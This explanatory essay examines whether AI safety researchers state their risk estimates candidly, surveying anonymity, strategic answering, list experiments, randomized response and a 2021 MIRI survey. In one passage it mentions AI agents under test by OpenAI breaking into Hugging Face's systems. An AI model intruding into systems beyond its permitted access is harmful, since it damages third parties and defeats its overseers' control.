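# Do AI safety researchers say what they think? Candor and anonymity in surveys, letters and public statements

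## Who asks AI safety researchers for their views, and what a candid answer is

AI safety researchers work to reduce harm from advanced AI. Some work at frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Others work at universities, nonprofits, or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff test new models for dangerous abilities. Outsiders can rarely examine a model before its release, and the worst harms under debate have not happened, so companies, funders and governments rely a good deal on what these researchers say they believe.

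Researchers may not say what they believe, because an employer, funder or colleague could learn of their answer and hold it against them. A researcher who fears for her job may describe a risk as smaller than she believes it is, while one who depends on grants for preventing catastrophes, or who wants a law passed, may describe it as larger.

AI safety researchers are a small group, and it is hard to say exactly who belongs to it. When the big AI companies declined to tell a Bloomberg columnist how many safety staff they had, the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to count them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The first three companies called the count too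 low, and Anthropic objected that safety work runs through all its key teams. Panels of outside experts have a different make-up. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was a Delphi study, in which experts give their judgments over several rounds. Of the 227 participants whose type of employer it reports, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and 9 (4%) at frontier AI companies, where people see the newest models first.

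### What the askers want to know

People who ask AI safety researchers for their views most often want their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Published figures cover almost the whole scale. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) puts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, at effectively zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for arriving at such a number. Nobody can check a p(doom) against a calculation, so a person who states a higher or lower number than they believe is unlikely to be caught.

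Lawmakers want to know about AI timelines and whether to slow development. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi relays a magazine's account of a September 2026 meeting in Washington where about six members of Congress asked Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, how much time they had and what to do.

Reporters also ask staff directly whether a given company deserves trust. In November 2026 The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* passed on Axios's reporting about staff at both companies who fear that new internal models are becoming too powerful to use safely, and who accuse management of putting the race ahead of safety. Managers have a reason to ask too. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies are afraid their staff will conclude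 they work for "the bad guys", because that would make it harder to hire and keep people. Funders have to decide which dangers deserve money, and the researchers who estimate those dangers are often the ones who apply for it.

### Candor and the ways of departing from it

A candid answer states what the person believes at the time, as fully as the question requires, whether or not the belief is correct. A researcher who sincerely puts the risk at 1% is candid even if the true risk is far higher. So is one who has gradually come to believe reassuring things about her employer. Comparing what she tells different audiences won't reveal that kind of error, because she tells them all the same thing. Skipping a question is harder to classify. It isn't lying, but if worried people skip the question more often than relaxed people do, the average risk estimate will be too low.

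Social scientists have several names for answers that are not candid, and the differences between them matter later.

- Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that one's audience approves of. A respondent who senses that the interviewer is a safety campaigner may claim more worry than he feels, perhaps without noticing.
- Strategic responding means choosing an answer for the effect it will have instead of for its accuracy: a researcher who believes the risk is 10% writes 40% because she expects senators to read the average.
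- Preference falsification is stating in public a view one does not hold in private, because of social pressure, as when an engineer who would like a slowdown tells a team meeting that the launch should go ahead.
- Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most people privately hold a view but each thinks few others do. Eight members of a team of ten might favor a pause, and none of them raise it because each expects to be alone.

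Anonymity weakens social pressure, but it doesn't weaken the motive for strategic responding, which is the wish to move a survey's average. A person may exaggerate more freely when nobody can tell who answered.

### Anonymous, confidential, and under one's own name

An attributed statement is a view that someone gives under their own name, such as Jacob Coxon's September 2026 post announcing that he had left Anthropic. Other statements tend to be called "anonymous", a word that covers two quite different arrangements.

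An anonymous answer is one that nobody, including the surveyor, can link to a person, such as a paper form without a name or code dropped in a box with two hundred others. A confidential answer is one that the surveyor can link to a person but promises not to reveal whose it is, such as a recorded interview later quoted as the words of "a researcher at a large lab". Under the strict standard in Roanoke College's *Confidentiality vs Anonymity*, researchers may not call a survey anonymous if they can connect an answer to a participant, even indirectly and even if only they can do so. People who answer confidentially depend on the surveyor's discretion and ability to resist hackers, courts and curious colleagues, while an anonymous survey should hold no identities to reveal.

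In practice, people may be able to work out who gave an "anonymous" answer from details such as employer and role, which is called re-identification. If a survey's published data include a row for a woman who leads an interpretability team at a company with one such team, her colleagues will know whose row it is. The Delphi panel included nine frontier-company staff. If the team had released individual answers alongside employer type, region and gender, some combinations would probably have fitted only one person. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research includes employment information among the data that can identify someone. Since its June 2026 revision, it also commits members to consider what readily available AI tools could do with the details they disclose.

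*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public about machine experience. The AI researchers were promised anonymity, and the plan was to remove all demographic and professional information, along with the open-text replies, from the shared data. Other scholars therefore cannot rerun the analysis of how researchers' answers vary with their background. This limits what the data can show about candor, because the most useful detail for that question would be each researcher's employer.

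Respondents' beliefs about their anonymity matter as much as their actual anonymity. *The online survey in qualitative research* describes "felt anonymity", the sense of being unidentifiable when nobody has guaranteed it. Survey software can record a respondent's IP address, for instance. Conversely, a researcher who is invited by work email, with a link that looks unique to her, may answer guardedly even if the form is anonymous.

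### Who may be listening

Respondents think of their employer first, because it can dismiss them. This mostly pushes them to understate the danger, at least when it comes from the employer's own products. In early October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reported that they think the firings may have a "chilling" effect on employees. The three are parties to a dispute and describe other people's fear at second hand, but their explanation needs little proof, since staff who do not know what they are allowed to say will be overly cautious.

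A nondisparagement agreement is a contract term that forbids criticizing a company, sometimes even after the signer has left. An engineer who accepts one on her way out may be unable to tell a reporter that her team skipped a safety test. But the law shields some reports of wrongdoing or danger, called protected disclosures, from retaliation and from contract terms. If a statute covers the skipped test, she can report it to the regulator despite the agreement. A worry that doesn't involve a broken rule, such as a high p(doom), may not be protected.

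Government employers restrict speech too. Shapira (2026), in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, describes Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who spent a year as a communications officer at the AI Security Institute, as having gone independent to speak her mind "unfiltered". Civil servants commonly accept limits on public comment, so her move is weak evidence about whether anyone there hides an estimate.

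Employees may also overstate their concern when their employer asks. If managers worry about losing staff, as Wiblin argues, an employee who wants a policy changed has a reason to sound more alarmed in an internal survey than he is. Skeptics go further and say that AI companies talk about catastrophe as marketing, or to win regulation that suits the incumbents. But thezvi argues that companies with such a plan would not discourage their own staff from discussing the subject, and he cites a set of interviews on existential risk in which former employees outnumbered current ones. This is evidence against a coordinated campaign, though the imbalance may also arise because the most worried people leave. Even if companies discourage such talk, individual employees could still exaggerate for their own reasons.

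Funders probably push researchers' stated concern about AI risk up more often than down. A foundation that pays for work on catastrophic risk has some reason to prefer applicants who think the risk is real, and applicants know it. A funder that values a measured tone, or has friends at an AI company, could have the opposite effect. Sometimes a funder also pays for the survey. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* received money from Longview Philanthropy and the Long Term Future Fund, which also support AI safety work, so a respondent who hoped for a grant from either might have had that in mind while answering.

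When peers ask, the pressure on a researcher's answer depends on which peers they are. A doctoral student has a reason to understate her estimate of extinction risk from AI in a machine learning department where talk of extinction sounds cranky, and to overstate it at a safety workshop where a low estimate sounds naive. In both places she risks her standing in the same group of a few hundred people, from which her future collaborators and referees will come.

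When addressing the public and lawmakers, some researchers will also soften a view to avoid causing panic or sounding like extremists, while others will state it more strongly to get action. Recent events have made the latter more tempting. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post, and that calls for a slowdown from company chiefs added to it. The surge shows other researchers how much attention one statement can attract, though it doesn't suggest that Coxon overstated his view.

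Respondents may lean toward what the person asking seems to want, which would mean expressing more alarm to a safety nonprofit and less to their company's human resources department. They may also say less. In *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey*, a comparison of online interview methods on sensitive questions, one participant held back detail because they knew several people at the university running the study and feared discovery. Most AI safety researchers surveyed about their field probably know someone connected with the survey.

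### Innocent reasons for a gap, and a test for concealment

Suppose a researcher tells a conference in March that the chance of an AI catastrophe is about 10%, and in October the average estimate in an anonymous survey of her company's safety staff is 30%. She may have understated her estimate at the conference, but there are at least five other possible explanations for the 20-point gap.

By "catastrophe" she may have meant extinction, while the survey may also have counted permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilization. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, "doom" can refer to any of the three. The same person with the same beliefs should give a higher number under a wider definition.

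The date of an estimate may matter because events can change people's views. Between March and October 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An estimate from before that attack is not evidence of what someone thought after it.

She may also have changed her mind because she heard an argument, without any news. This can happen in an evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports anonymous estimates from 89 people before and after they attended an event at Harvard. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Most respondents were from outside academia, and specialists may well change their views less. Still, her two statements could differ by that much without her having hidden anything.

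A researcher's public estimate may differ from a survey average because the survey includes other people's answers. Expert estimates run from about zero to 99%, so the average depends heavily on who responds. Promising privacy can also change who responds. In *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate* (2014), a trial with US veterans, Murdoch, Simon and colleagues suspected that different levels of privacy had attracted different kinds of respondents more than they had changed anyone's honesty.

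Finally, she may have simplified her view for the conference. Her full view might be 5% if governments regulate well and 40% if they do not, with wide uncertainty about which will happen. "About 10%" summarizes that poorly, but people giving short talks make poor summaries without meaning to mislead.

To show concealment, a study therefore has to ask the same person the same question at about the same time, changing only the audience. In the invented case, the researcher would answer the question on Monday, on a form she believes nobody can trace, and again on Thursday, under her own name for publication. If the first answer is 30% and the second 10%, the audience is by far the most likely cause. With many participants, half should give the named answer first, since people who have committed to a number tend to repeat it. Outsiders also need the exact wording and the dates, which AAPOR requires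 its members to disclose when they release results.

Comparing a person's anonymous answer with their public one is hard because real anonymity removes the link between them. The Harvard study matched each person's estimates without collecting identifying information, but both estimates came from one survey, and no similar method links an unsigned form to a speech. A surveyor who promises confidentiality can link the two answers, but respondents then know that the surveyor can see who said what. Experimenters usually don't compare the same person's answers. They randomly assign people to more or less private versions of a question, which can measure average differences but can't identify who concealed their views.

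Most evidence about AI safety researchers meets only some of the conditions needed to show that they hold back their views, and each missing condition leaves room for an explanation other than a lack of candor. When a researcher sounds more pessimistic after leaving a company, the audience has changed, but time has also passed and the question is usually different. The researcher may also have left because their views had changed.

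A gap between a researcher's named and anonymous answers shows that the audience affected what she said, but not which answer is candid. The named statement seems more likely to be the strategic one, but the private 30% could be strategic instead if she expected the survey average to reach Congress. If the two answers match, she may have been frank both times, or she may not have trusted the form to be anonymous.

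## What theory and experiments say about honesty in surveys

Economists have used a game to model strategic responding, in which people choose an answer for its effect. In the game, a policymaker polls people who know different things and want different policies, then sets a policy according to their answers.

When a poll influences policy, universal honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answer, if the poll is small but not if it is large. Suppose a senator asks AI safety researchers whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 10%, and plans stricter rules the more of them say yes. One researcher thinks the chance is 8%, so her honest answer is no, but she wants the rules that would follow if the share of yes answers were five points higher than honest answers would produce. If the senator polls four people, a false yes from her raises the share by 25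 points, 20 more than she wants, so she does better to answer no and accept rules that are 5 points too lax. If the senator polls 44 people, a false yes raises the share by only 2.3 points and brings the rules closer to what she wants, so she has a reason to lie.

But a small poll protects against lying only when the possible answers are coarse. If the senator asks for a percentage, as people asking about p(doom) usually do, a respondent can inflate hers by exactly as much as she needs, even in a poll of four.

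A large poll can be informative even if some respondents lie. In some equilibria, moderates tell the truth and extremists bias their answers, and a policymaker who understands this can still recover everything the respondents know. This requires the policymaker and the respondents to want broadly similar things. If the policymaker's preferences are far from everyone else's, some information is always lost. That might happen when a typical senator reads a survey of safety researchers who nearly all want tighter rules than the senator does. A senator who takes the answers at face value gets a biased average. The margin of error is also misleading, because the usual formula accounts only for chance in who answered.

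### How far one exaggeration moves the result

An exaggerated answer can raise a survey's mean without changing its median. Suppose 44 people, the number who answered one survey of AI safety researchers, give a median answer of 30%. If one respondent believes 40% but writes 95% to alarm lawmakers, she raises the mean by 1.25 points (55 divided by 44). The median is the midpoint between the 22nd and 23rd answers in order of size. It stays at 30% because her honest answer would already have been in the upper half, unless that answer was one of the middle two. If ten people who believe 40% did the same thing, the mean would rise by 12.5 points, and the median still wouldn't move as long as none of their honest answers was one of the middle two.

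The median gives much less protection when false answers move from one side of it to the other. Suppose five of 44 respondents believe 40% but write 5% because their employer dislikes alarming numbers. The mean falls by about 4 points. The median falls to the midpoint of the 17th and 18th lowest honest answers, which could be 28% or 10% depending on how the answers bunch. The median therefore helps against alarmed people who exaggerate their alarm, but does little about alarmed people who pretend to be calm.

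Reporting only the median also hides honest extreme answers. If ten of the 44 respondents sincerely believe 95%, readers won't learn that from the median. Publishing every answer would fix this, but in a survey this small, it could let someone identify respondents.

### Reputation and group pressure

Answers given under one's own name also affect the respondent's reputation. Colleagues often have to judge forecasters before anyone knows who was right, so they compare them with each other. If good forecasters tend to notice the same evidence, agreeing with others makes a forecaster look competent, and a forecaster with contrary evidence has a reason to suppress it. Being wrong also does less harm to a forecaster's reputation when others made the same mistake. Economists call the resulting shift toward the consensus herding. For example, when the consensus is 10%, a researcher whose honest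 estimate is 25% might say 12%.

Contests, by contrast, can reward forecasters for moving away from the consensus. Suppose ten forecasters each name a year for some AI milestone, and a newspaper will celebrate whoever comes closest. Nine say 2035, which is also the tenth forecaster's best guess. If she says 2035 too, all ten tie and she has one chance in ten of getting the attention. If she says 2034, she wins alone whenever the milestone arrives in 2034 or earlier, which she might think 40% likely. She therefore has a better chance of winning if she names a year other than the one she thinks most likely.

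Forecasts of AI timelines can eventually be checked, so forecasters can compete on accuracy. Estimates of extinction risk can't be settled this way, because survival is consistent with a sincere estimate of 30%, and after an extinction nobody would be left to credit the forecasters who were right. A researcher's reputation for good judgment about extinction therefore has to depend on what colleagues already think, which probably encourages herding. But different circles consider different numbers sensible, so the result may be several clusters of estimates that look like independent disagreement.

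People can herd when they say what they expect, and they misstate what they want for similar reasons. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) apply the idea to dictatorships in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*. A dictator needs to know how much support he has, but his citizens have good reason to exaggerate it. Blair, Coppock and Moor suspect that such exaggeration explains polls in which 89% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin and 93% of Chinese respondents supported the central government. They also mention accounts of the fall of the Berlin Wall in which small protests in Leipzig showed East Germans how many of their neighbors also disliked the regime.

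A small difference in one person's willingness to speak can change what a whole group says in public, even when everyone's private opinions stay the same. In a hypothetical team of ten engineers, all privately favor a pause, but they differ in how many others must speak up before they will. One needs nobody, the next needs one other person, and so on up to nine. The first engineer speaks, which prompts the second, and soon all ten have spoken. If the second engineer needs two others instead of one, the first speaks and nobody follows. A visitor would find unanimous support for a pause in the first case and a lone dissenter in the second, but an honest anonymous poll would show all ten in favor both times.

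### When a question is sensitive

Blair and colleagues set out four conditions, all of which must hold before the sensitivity of a question biases someone's answer:

1. The respondent has a person or organization in mind while answering, which they call a social referent.
2. She believes that the referent can work out her answer, at least roughly.
3. She believes that the referent prefers a particular answer.
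4. She expects that a different answer would cost her or someone else something, such as embarrassment, money or physical safety.

They count employers among those whom respondents may fear, and cite research on Russian voters whose bosses had special ways to retaliate. An engineer at an AI company who answers a question about that company's handling of risk could easily meet all four conditions. A university researcher who answers the same question may meet none, unless she hopes to work there. So the bias should vary within a single survey and be larger when employees answer about their own company than about AI in general.

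The researcher who writes 95% to alarm a senator doesn't fit this scheme, because she doesn't care whether anyone can trace the answer.

Blair and colleagues define the bias as the share of people who give an answer minus the share for whom it is true. Suppose 60% of a company's safety staff think it is moving too fast, and one in five of those people denies it. The survey result will be 48%, a bias of −12 points. If only 10% think so, the same rate of denial gives a bias of −2 points. A survey average can therefore have a small bias even when people with something to hide often lie, if there are few of them.

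### Experiments on anonymity

To measure how much anonymity increases honesty, an experimenter needs to know the truth from another source, which is rare. Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates and had independent evidence about cheating for 79 of them. Some students answered under a promise of confidentiality and others answered anonymously. Of those who had cheated, 25% admitted it under confidentiality and 74% under anonymity.

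The sample is small. Even if all 79 students had cheated and were split evenly between the two conditions, the 49-point gap would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way. But an effect of 30 points, the low end of that range, would still be very large. Ong and Weiss also told students that certain behavior was either common or rare, but this had no effect on what they admitted. These students apparently cared much more about who could see their answers than about whether others behaved the same way.

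If the effect found in students is even half as large among professionals, confidential surveys could miss a good part of what they would say when their answers couldn't be traced to them.

*Sensitive questions in surveys*, a 2007 review by Tourangeau and Yan, covers research on drug use, abortion and sexual behavior. It concludes that misreporting is quite common and largely situational, depending on whether respondents have anything embarrassing to report and on how the surveyor designed the survey. Blair and colleagues cite its finding that 30% to 70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreport their use. In one set of face-to-face interviews, 75% of people who had committed welfare or unemployment benefit fraud denied it. If misreporting is situational, it makes little sense to divide AI safety researchers into candid and uncandid ones, because the same person may be frank on a paper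 form and guarded on a video call.

Few early experiments on anonymity checked whether participants believed they would be anonymous. Later experiments on disclosure found that superficial cues can raise or lower people's concern about privacy, but that these cues stop mattering when the experimenter mentions privacy at the start. Staff at AI companies, who handle confidential information daily, probably resemble the participants who were already thinking about privacy, so a friendly-looking form is unlikely to relax them much.

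### Paying scientists for the truth

Most of this research uses students or the general public. An important exception is an experiment in which three behavioral scientists e-mailed an anonymous survey to 5,964 psychologists at major US universities. They asked whether the psychologists had personally engaged in ten questionable research practices, from leaving measures out of a paper to falsifying data. About 36% (2,155 people) responded, and a third of them stopped before the end.

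Respondents in the control group learned that the surveyors would donate to charity on their behalf. The others learned that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as judged by a scoring rule called the Bayesian truth serum. The rule uses each person's answer and their guess about how many others will give that answer, and it gives higher scores to answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% of respondents admit to a practice and the typical guess was 20%, a "yes" scores log₂(30/20), or +0.58, and a "no" scores log₂(70/80), or −0.19. Respondents also receive a score for how well they guess the distribution.

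This favors honesty because people treat their own case as evidence. Someone who has done a thing usually thinks it is more common than other people do. She should therefore expect them to underestimate how common it is, which makes her true answer the one most likely to turn out more common than predicted.

| Practice | Admitted, control group | Admitted, truth-serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving some measures out of a paper | 63.4% | 66.5% |
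| Stopping data collection early because the hoped-for result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as if predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Admissions rose significantly for only two of the ten practices, early stopping and relabeled predictions, after a strict correction for ten comparisons. The increase for falsified data was proportionally large but is based on very few people. Across the other nine practices, the average admission rate rose from 33.0% to 36.6%. The incentive raised admissions more for practices that respondents found harder to defend, but this pattern was much weaker without the falsification item.

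So even anonymous scientists withheld some information, and the incentive got them to reveal a modest part of it. The psychologists never saw the formula, only a statement that it existed and a link to the *Science* article that describes it. The experiment therefore tested whether people are more honest when they believe that a lie will cost a charity money.

The surveyors also asked each psychologist what share of colleagues had engaged in each practice, and what share of those would admit it. The guesses about admission allow a separate estimate. For example, if 20% admit something, and respondents think half of the people who did it would admit it, the true figure is about 40%. Combining the measures gave an estimate of 9% for falsifying data, compared with the 1.7% who admitted it. Guesses about colleagues may rest on gossip, but the questions would be easy to add to a survey of AI safety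 researchers, who could estimate how many of their colleagues put the risk above 10% and how many of those would say so. If their estimates were far below the share of respondents who themselves put the risk above 10%, that would suggest pluralistic ignorance.

The answer options had a bigger effect than the money. In a smaller survey, 133 people at a behavioral research conference answered questions about 25 practices. Those who could answer only yes or no admitted to 3.8 practices on average, while those who could choose "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" admitted to 6.0. People who have done something once seem to answer "no" when the only other option is "yes", so a survey that asks whether staff have ever softened a risk assessment should offer "once or twice" as an answer.

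### Hiding one answer among others

Surveyors can also design the question so that no individual answer gives the respondent away. Blair and colleagues study the list experiment, which would work like this on the staff of an AI company:

1. The surveyor writes four harmless statements, such as "I read a novel last month" and "I have lived in more than two countries", and one sensitive statement: "My employer should stop its current training run."
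2. A random half of the staff, the control group, sees only the four harmless statements. The other half sees all five.
3. Each person reports how many of the statements are true for them, without indicating which.
4. The surveyor subtracts the control group's average count from the other group's average.

If the averages are 1.8 and 2.2, an estimated 40% of the staff want the training run to stop. The subtraction works because the random split makes the harmless statements add about the same amount to both averages. The method assumes that people count honestly and that the fifth statement doesn't change how they count the other four. Of 166 list experiments with enough data to test the second assumption, 160 passed.

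Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. From the counts they print, the control group averaged 1.73 items. People whose list also included receiving money from a party or politician averaged 1.93, so about 20% had received some. A third group, whose extra item was having voted for someone because of such money, averaged 1.96, or about 23%. The second share can't really be larger than the first, since only people who received money could have voted because of it. But with groups of about 600, each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so noise alone could explain the contradiction. The list estimate for votes influenced by money was still clearly higher than the share who admitted it when asked directly, while the two figures for receiving money were similar. People seem to have been more willing to admit taking money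 than to admit that it influenced their vote.

A list experiment hides each person's answer to the sensitive statement by asking only how many statements they agree with, but this fails at the extremes. Someone who reports five out of five has agreed with the sensitive statement, and someone who reports zero has rejected it. In small fields, colleagues may also know the answers to the harmless items. If a manager knows that exactly two of the harmless statements are true of an employee, a count of three reveals that the employee agreed with the sensitive one. Harmless items about novels are therefore safer than items about publications, which colleagues are more likely to know about.

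The randomized response technique uses chance to protect respondents. Musch's *Honest Answers to Embarrassing Questions* describes a version in which a coin or dice decides whether the respondent answers honestly or says "yes" regardless. The surveyor never learns the result of the toss or roll, so a "yes" proves nothing about the respondent.

With a fair coin, about half of respondents get tails and say yes automatically, while the rest answer honestly. The estimated share who hold the sensitive view is twice the share of yes answers, minus one. Suppose 300 people answer and 60 of them, or 20%, hold the view. About 150 get tails and say yes. Of the 150 who get heads, about 30 hold the view and say yes. That makes about 180 yes answers, only a third of them from people who hold the view. The share of yes answers is 60%, and twice 0.6 minus one is 0.2, which matches the true share.

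The technique depends on people following an uncomfortable instruction. Someone who doesn't want her employer's training run stopped may be unwilling to say she does just because a coin came up tails. If one in ten respondents says no whatever the coin shows, the yes answers drop from 180 to 162, and the estimate falls from 20% to 8%.

The crosswise model avoids this by leaving people no safe answer. Respondents see the sensitive question and an innocent one whose chance of a "yes" the surveyor knows, such as whether their mother was born in the first three months of the year. They report only whether their two answers are the same or different. If a quarter of mothers have birthdays in those months, the estimated share who hold the sensitive view is 1.5 minus twice the share of "same" answers. However, careless answers create false positives. If nobody holds the view and a fifth of respondents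 answer at random, the estimate will be about 10%.

Tests of the crosswise model have given mixed results. In an online experiment, 664 people could earn a reward by solving three anagrams, one of them virtually unsolvable, and 15.5% claimed to have solved more than they had. Asking directly about cheating gave an estimate of 5.1%, while the crosswise question gave 13.0%, much closer to the actual rate. But in an online survey of 6,037 people on student misconduct, the results depended heavily on practical details of the design, and false positives may account for the highest estimates.

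These techniques don't necessarily make people feel safer, either. In *Nothing but the truth?*, a 2021 experiment, participants told to answer honestly rated the confidentiality of a direct question at 4.66 and that of a crosswise question at 4.78, a difference that chance could easily explain. AI safety researchers are better at probability than most people and might appreciate the protection more, but they might also be quicker to suspect that online software is logging the coin toss.

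### The price of hiding answers in a small field

Hidden answers are noisy, and noise is expensive when there are few people to ask. Blair and colleagues give the variance of a list estimate as

[p(1 − p) + 4V + 4C] ÷ (N − 1)

where p is the true share, V is the variance of the control group's counts, C is the covariance between those counts and the sensitive answer, and N is the number of respondents. For an unbiased direct question the variance is just p(1 − p) ÷ (N − 1).

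Suppose half the staff hold the view, V is 1, C is zero, and 300 people respond. The list estimate's variance is 4.25 ÷ 299, or 0.0142. The square root is 0.119, and 1.96 times that gives a 95% margin of about 23 points either way. The direct question's margin is about 6 points. The same assumptions give these margins for the other designs:

| Design | 300 respondents | 75 respondents |
|---|---|---|
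| Direct question | ±6 points | ±11 points |
| Randomized response with a fair coin | ±10 points | ±20 points |
| Two list experiments on the same people | ±17 points | ±33 points |
| One list experiment | ±23 points | ±47 points |

With 75 respondents, a list experiment's estimate of 50% would be compatible with anything from 3% to 97%. The double version, in which everyone answers two lists and sees the sensitive item in one, halves the variance but is still too imprecise to be of much use. Choosing harmless items whose answers vary less would also help.

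Even if all 373 safety staff whom Glass.ai counted took part in a list experiment, the margin of error would be about 21 points, because only half of them would see the sensitive item and the harmless items would add noise to the answers. If they all answered a direct question instead, there would be no sampling error.

People who exaggerate also distort list experiments more than direct questions. With 75 respondents, about 37 see the long list. If one of them claims all five items when only two are true, the estimate rises by 8 percentage points. One false yes to a direct question put to all 75 would raise it by 1.3.

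### How large the distortion usually is

To find out how large the bias in direct questions usually is, Blair and colleagues searched for every list experiment up to the end of 2017. They found 487, and for 264 of them they could compare the list estimate with a direct question on a topic where researchers had predicted a bias. Where researchers expected people to hide something, the direct estimate was 3.5 points lower than the list estimate on average, according to the paper's *Errata*, which corrects the figure of 3 points in the main text. Where they expected people to overclaim, the direct estimate was about 12 points higher.

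The average bias differs a lot by topic. People overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by 14 points and understated vote buying by about 8. For prejudice about race, religion and sexual orientation, the average bias was indistinguishable from zero, which surprised the authors.

The 49-point gap that Ong and Weiss found is much larger than these figures, but it covers only students who had cheated, while Blair and colleagues measured bias across everyone in a sample. If a tenth of the students had cheated, a 49-point gap among the cheaters would have moved the overall estimate by about 5 points.

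Comparing list experiments with direct questions also gives weaker evidence than checking answers against known facts. Blair and colleagues warn that they may have found little bias partly because the method is noisy, and say only that they can rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points in most cases. They estimate that 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate. Only 59 were large enough both to improve on a direct question and to detect a bias reliably. According to the *Errata*, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents is the better choice only when the bias exceeds 5.6 points, and it reliably detects only biases of about 16 points or more.

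### From students and voters to AI safety researchers

The largest bias in the collection comes from countries where the government might read the answers and punish people for the wrong ones. An AI company can't imprison its staff, but it can fire them, and they know which answers it would like. Questions about their employer therefore seem closer to the authoritarian case than to the questions about prejudice, where respondents risked little more than an interviewer's disapproval. That suggests a moderate or large bias when employees are asked about their employer and a smaller one when they are asked about AI risk in general. This is an argument from analogy, and even among the studies of authoritarian regimes, the plausible range for a new study runs from −14 to +42 points.

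In studies of cheating, drug use and research misconduct, almost nobody falsely confesses, so experimenters can usually treat a higher rate of admission as more truthful. They can't assume that a higher p(doom) is more truthful, because researchers may exaggerate the risk as well as understate it. The median and spread of the answers would help to detect exaggeration, since a few strategic answers near 100% would pull the mean far above the median, but a few sincere pessimists would have the same effect.

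There is also no record to check a researcher's beliefs against, as there was for the students who had cheated. The nearest substitute would be things she wrote or did before she had any reason to manage her image, such as old private messages or how she invested her savings, and few people would share those.

List experiments and the usual forms of randomized response need a yes or no answer, so a surveyor would have to ask whether the risk is above, say, 10%, which loses most of what people want to know about p(doom). These designs fit better with questions about conduct inside companies, such as whether someone has kept a safety concern to herself, though the field may be too small even for those. Blair and colleagues point to simpler measures that don't add noise, such as secret ballots and self-administered forms. These separate answers from respondents only temporarily, because researchers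 can often link them again later. In one study of participation in riots, the researcher linked answers to individuals only through a random code that she could match at her home institution, out of reach of the local authorities. An outside organization could do something similar for AI company staff who worry mainly about their employer, but this wouldn't help those who worry about the outside organization.

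Finally, Blair and colleagues assume that every respondent has one true answer, and note that this assumption fails for people who have no definite belief. Whether someone cheated on an exam has a true answer, but many researchers may never have settled on a probability of extinction. They may come up with one when asked, influenced by the wording and by who is asking.

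## Surveys of AI safety researchers and their promises of anonymity

People who survey AI safety researchers have mostly asked them directly for a probability and promised some discretion about who gave which number. They have not used list experiments or truth-telling incentives, so a respondent's candor depends on whether she trusts the surveyor and how much she expects the published results to reveal.

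### Bensinger's 2021 survey

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent a two-question survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. MIRI's staff are among the most pessimistic in the field. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts passed the survey on to their colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Over 23 days, 44 people (about 38%) replied.

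Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In the first question the cause was too little technical safety research, and in the second it was AI systems that didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. Respondents could type any number. They could also leave a comment, tick boxes for technical or governance research, and name their employer if they wished. The average was about 30% and the median 20% for the first question, and the average was about 40% and the median 30% for the second.

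Bensinger partly wanted to test his suspicion, formed over years of conversations at various organizations, that researchers who published risk estimates were more optimistic than those who kept quiet. He argued that a scientist who calls a risk small but worth attention sounds sober, while one who calls it large sounds like a doomsday prophet. Pessimists might also fear starting a panic that made companies race harder, or being accused of starting one. He thought similar worries had led scientists to understate the risk of COVID in early 2020. If the first few people to publish a number happened to be optimists, other optimists might also have found it easier to follow them.

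In 2017 the surveyor had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organizations would put more than a 10% chance on a permanent, drastic loss of the future's value because nobody had solved some technical safety problem. In 2021, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) gave more than 10% on the first question, and he reported that this cast doubt on his prediction. If he had been steering his colleagues toward alarm, the result would probably have been closer to his forecast.

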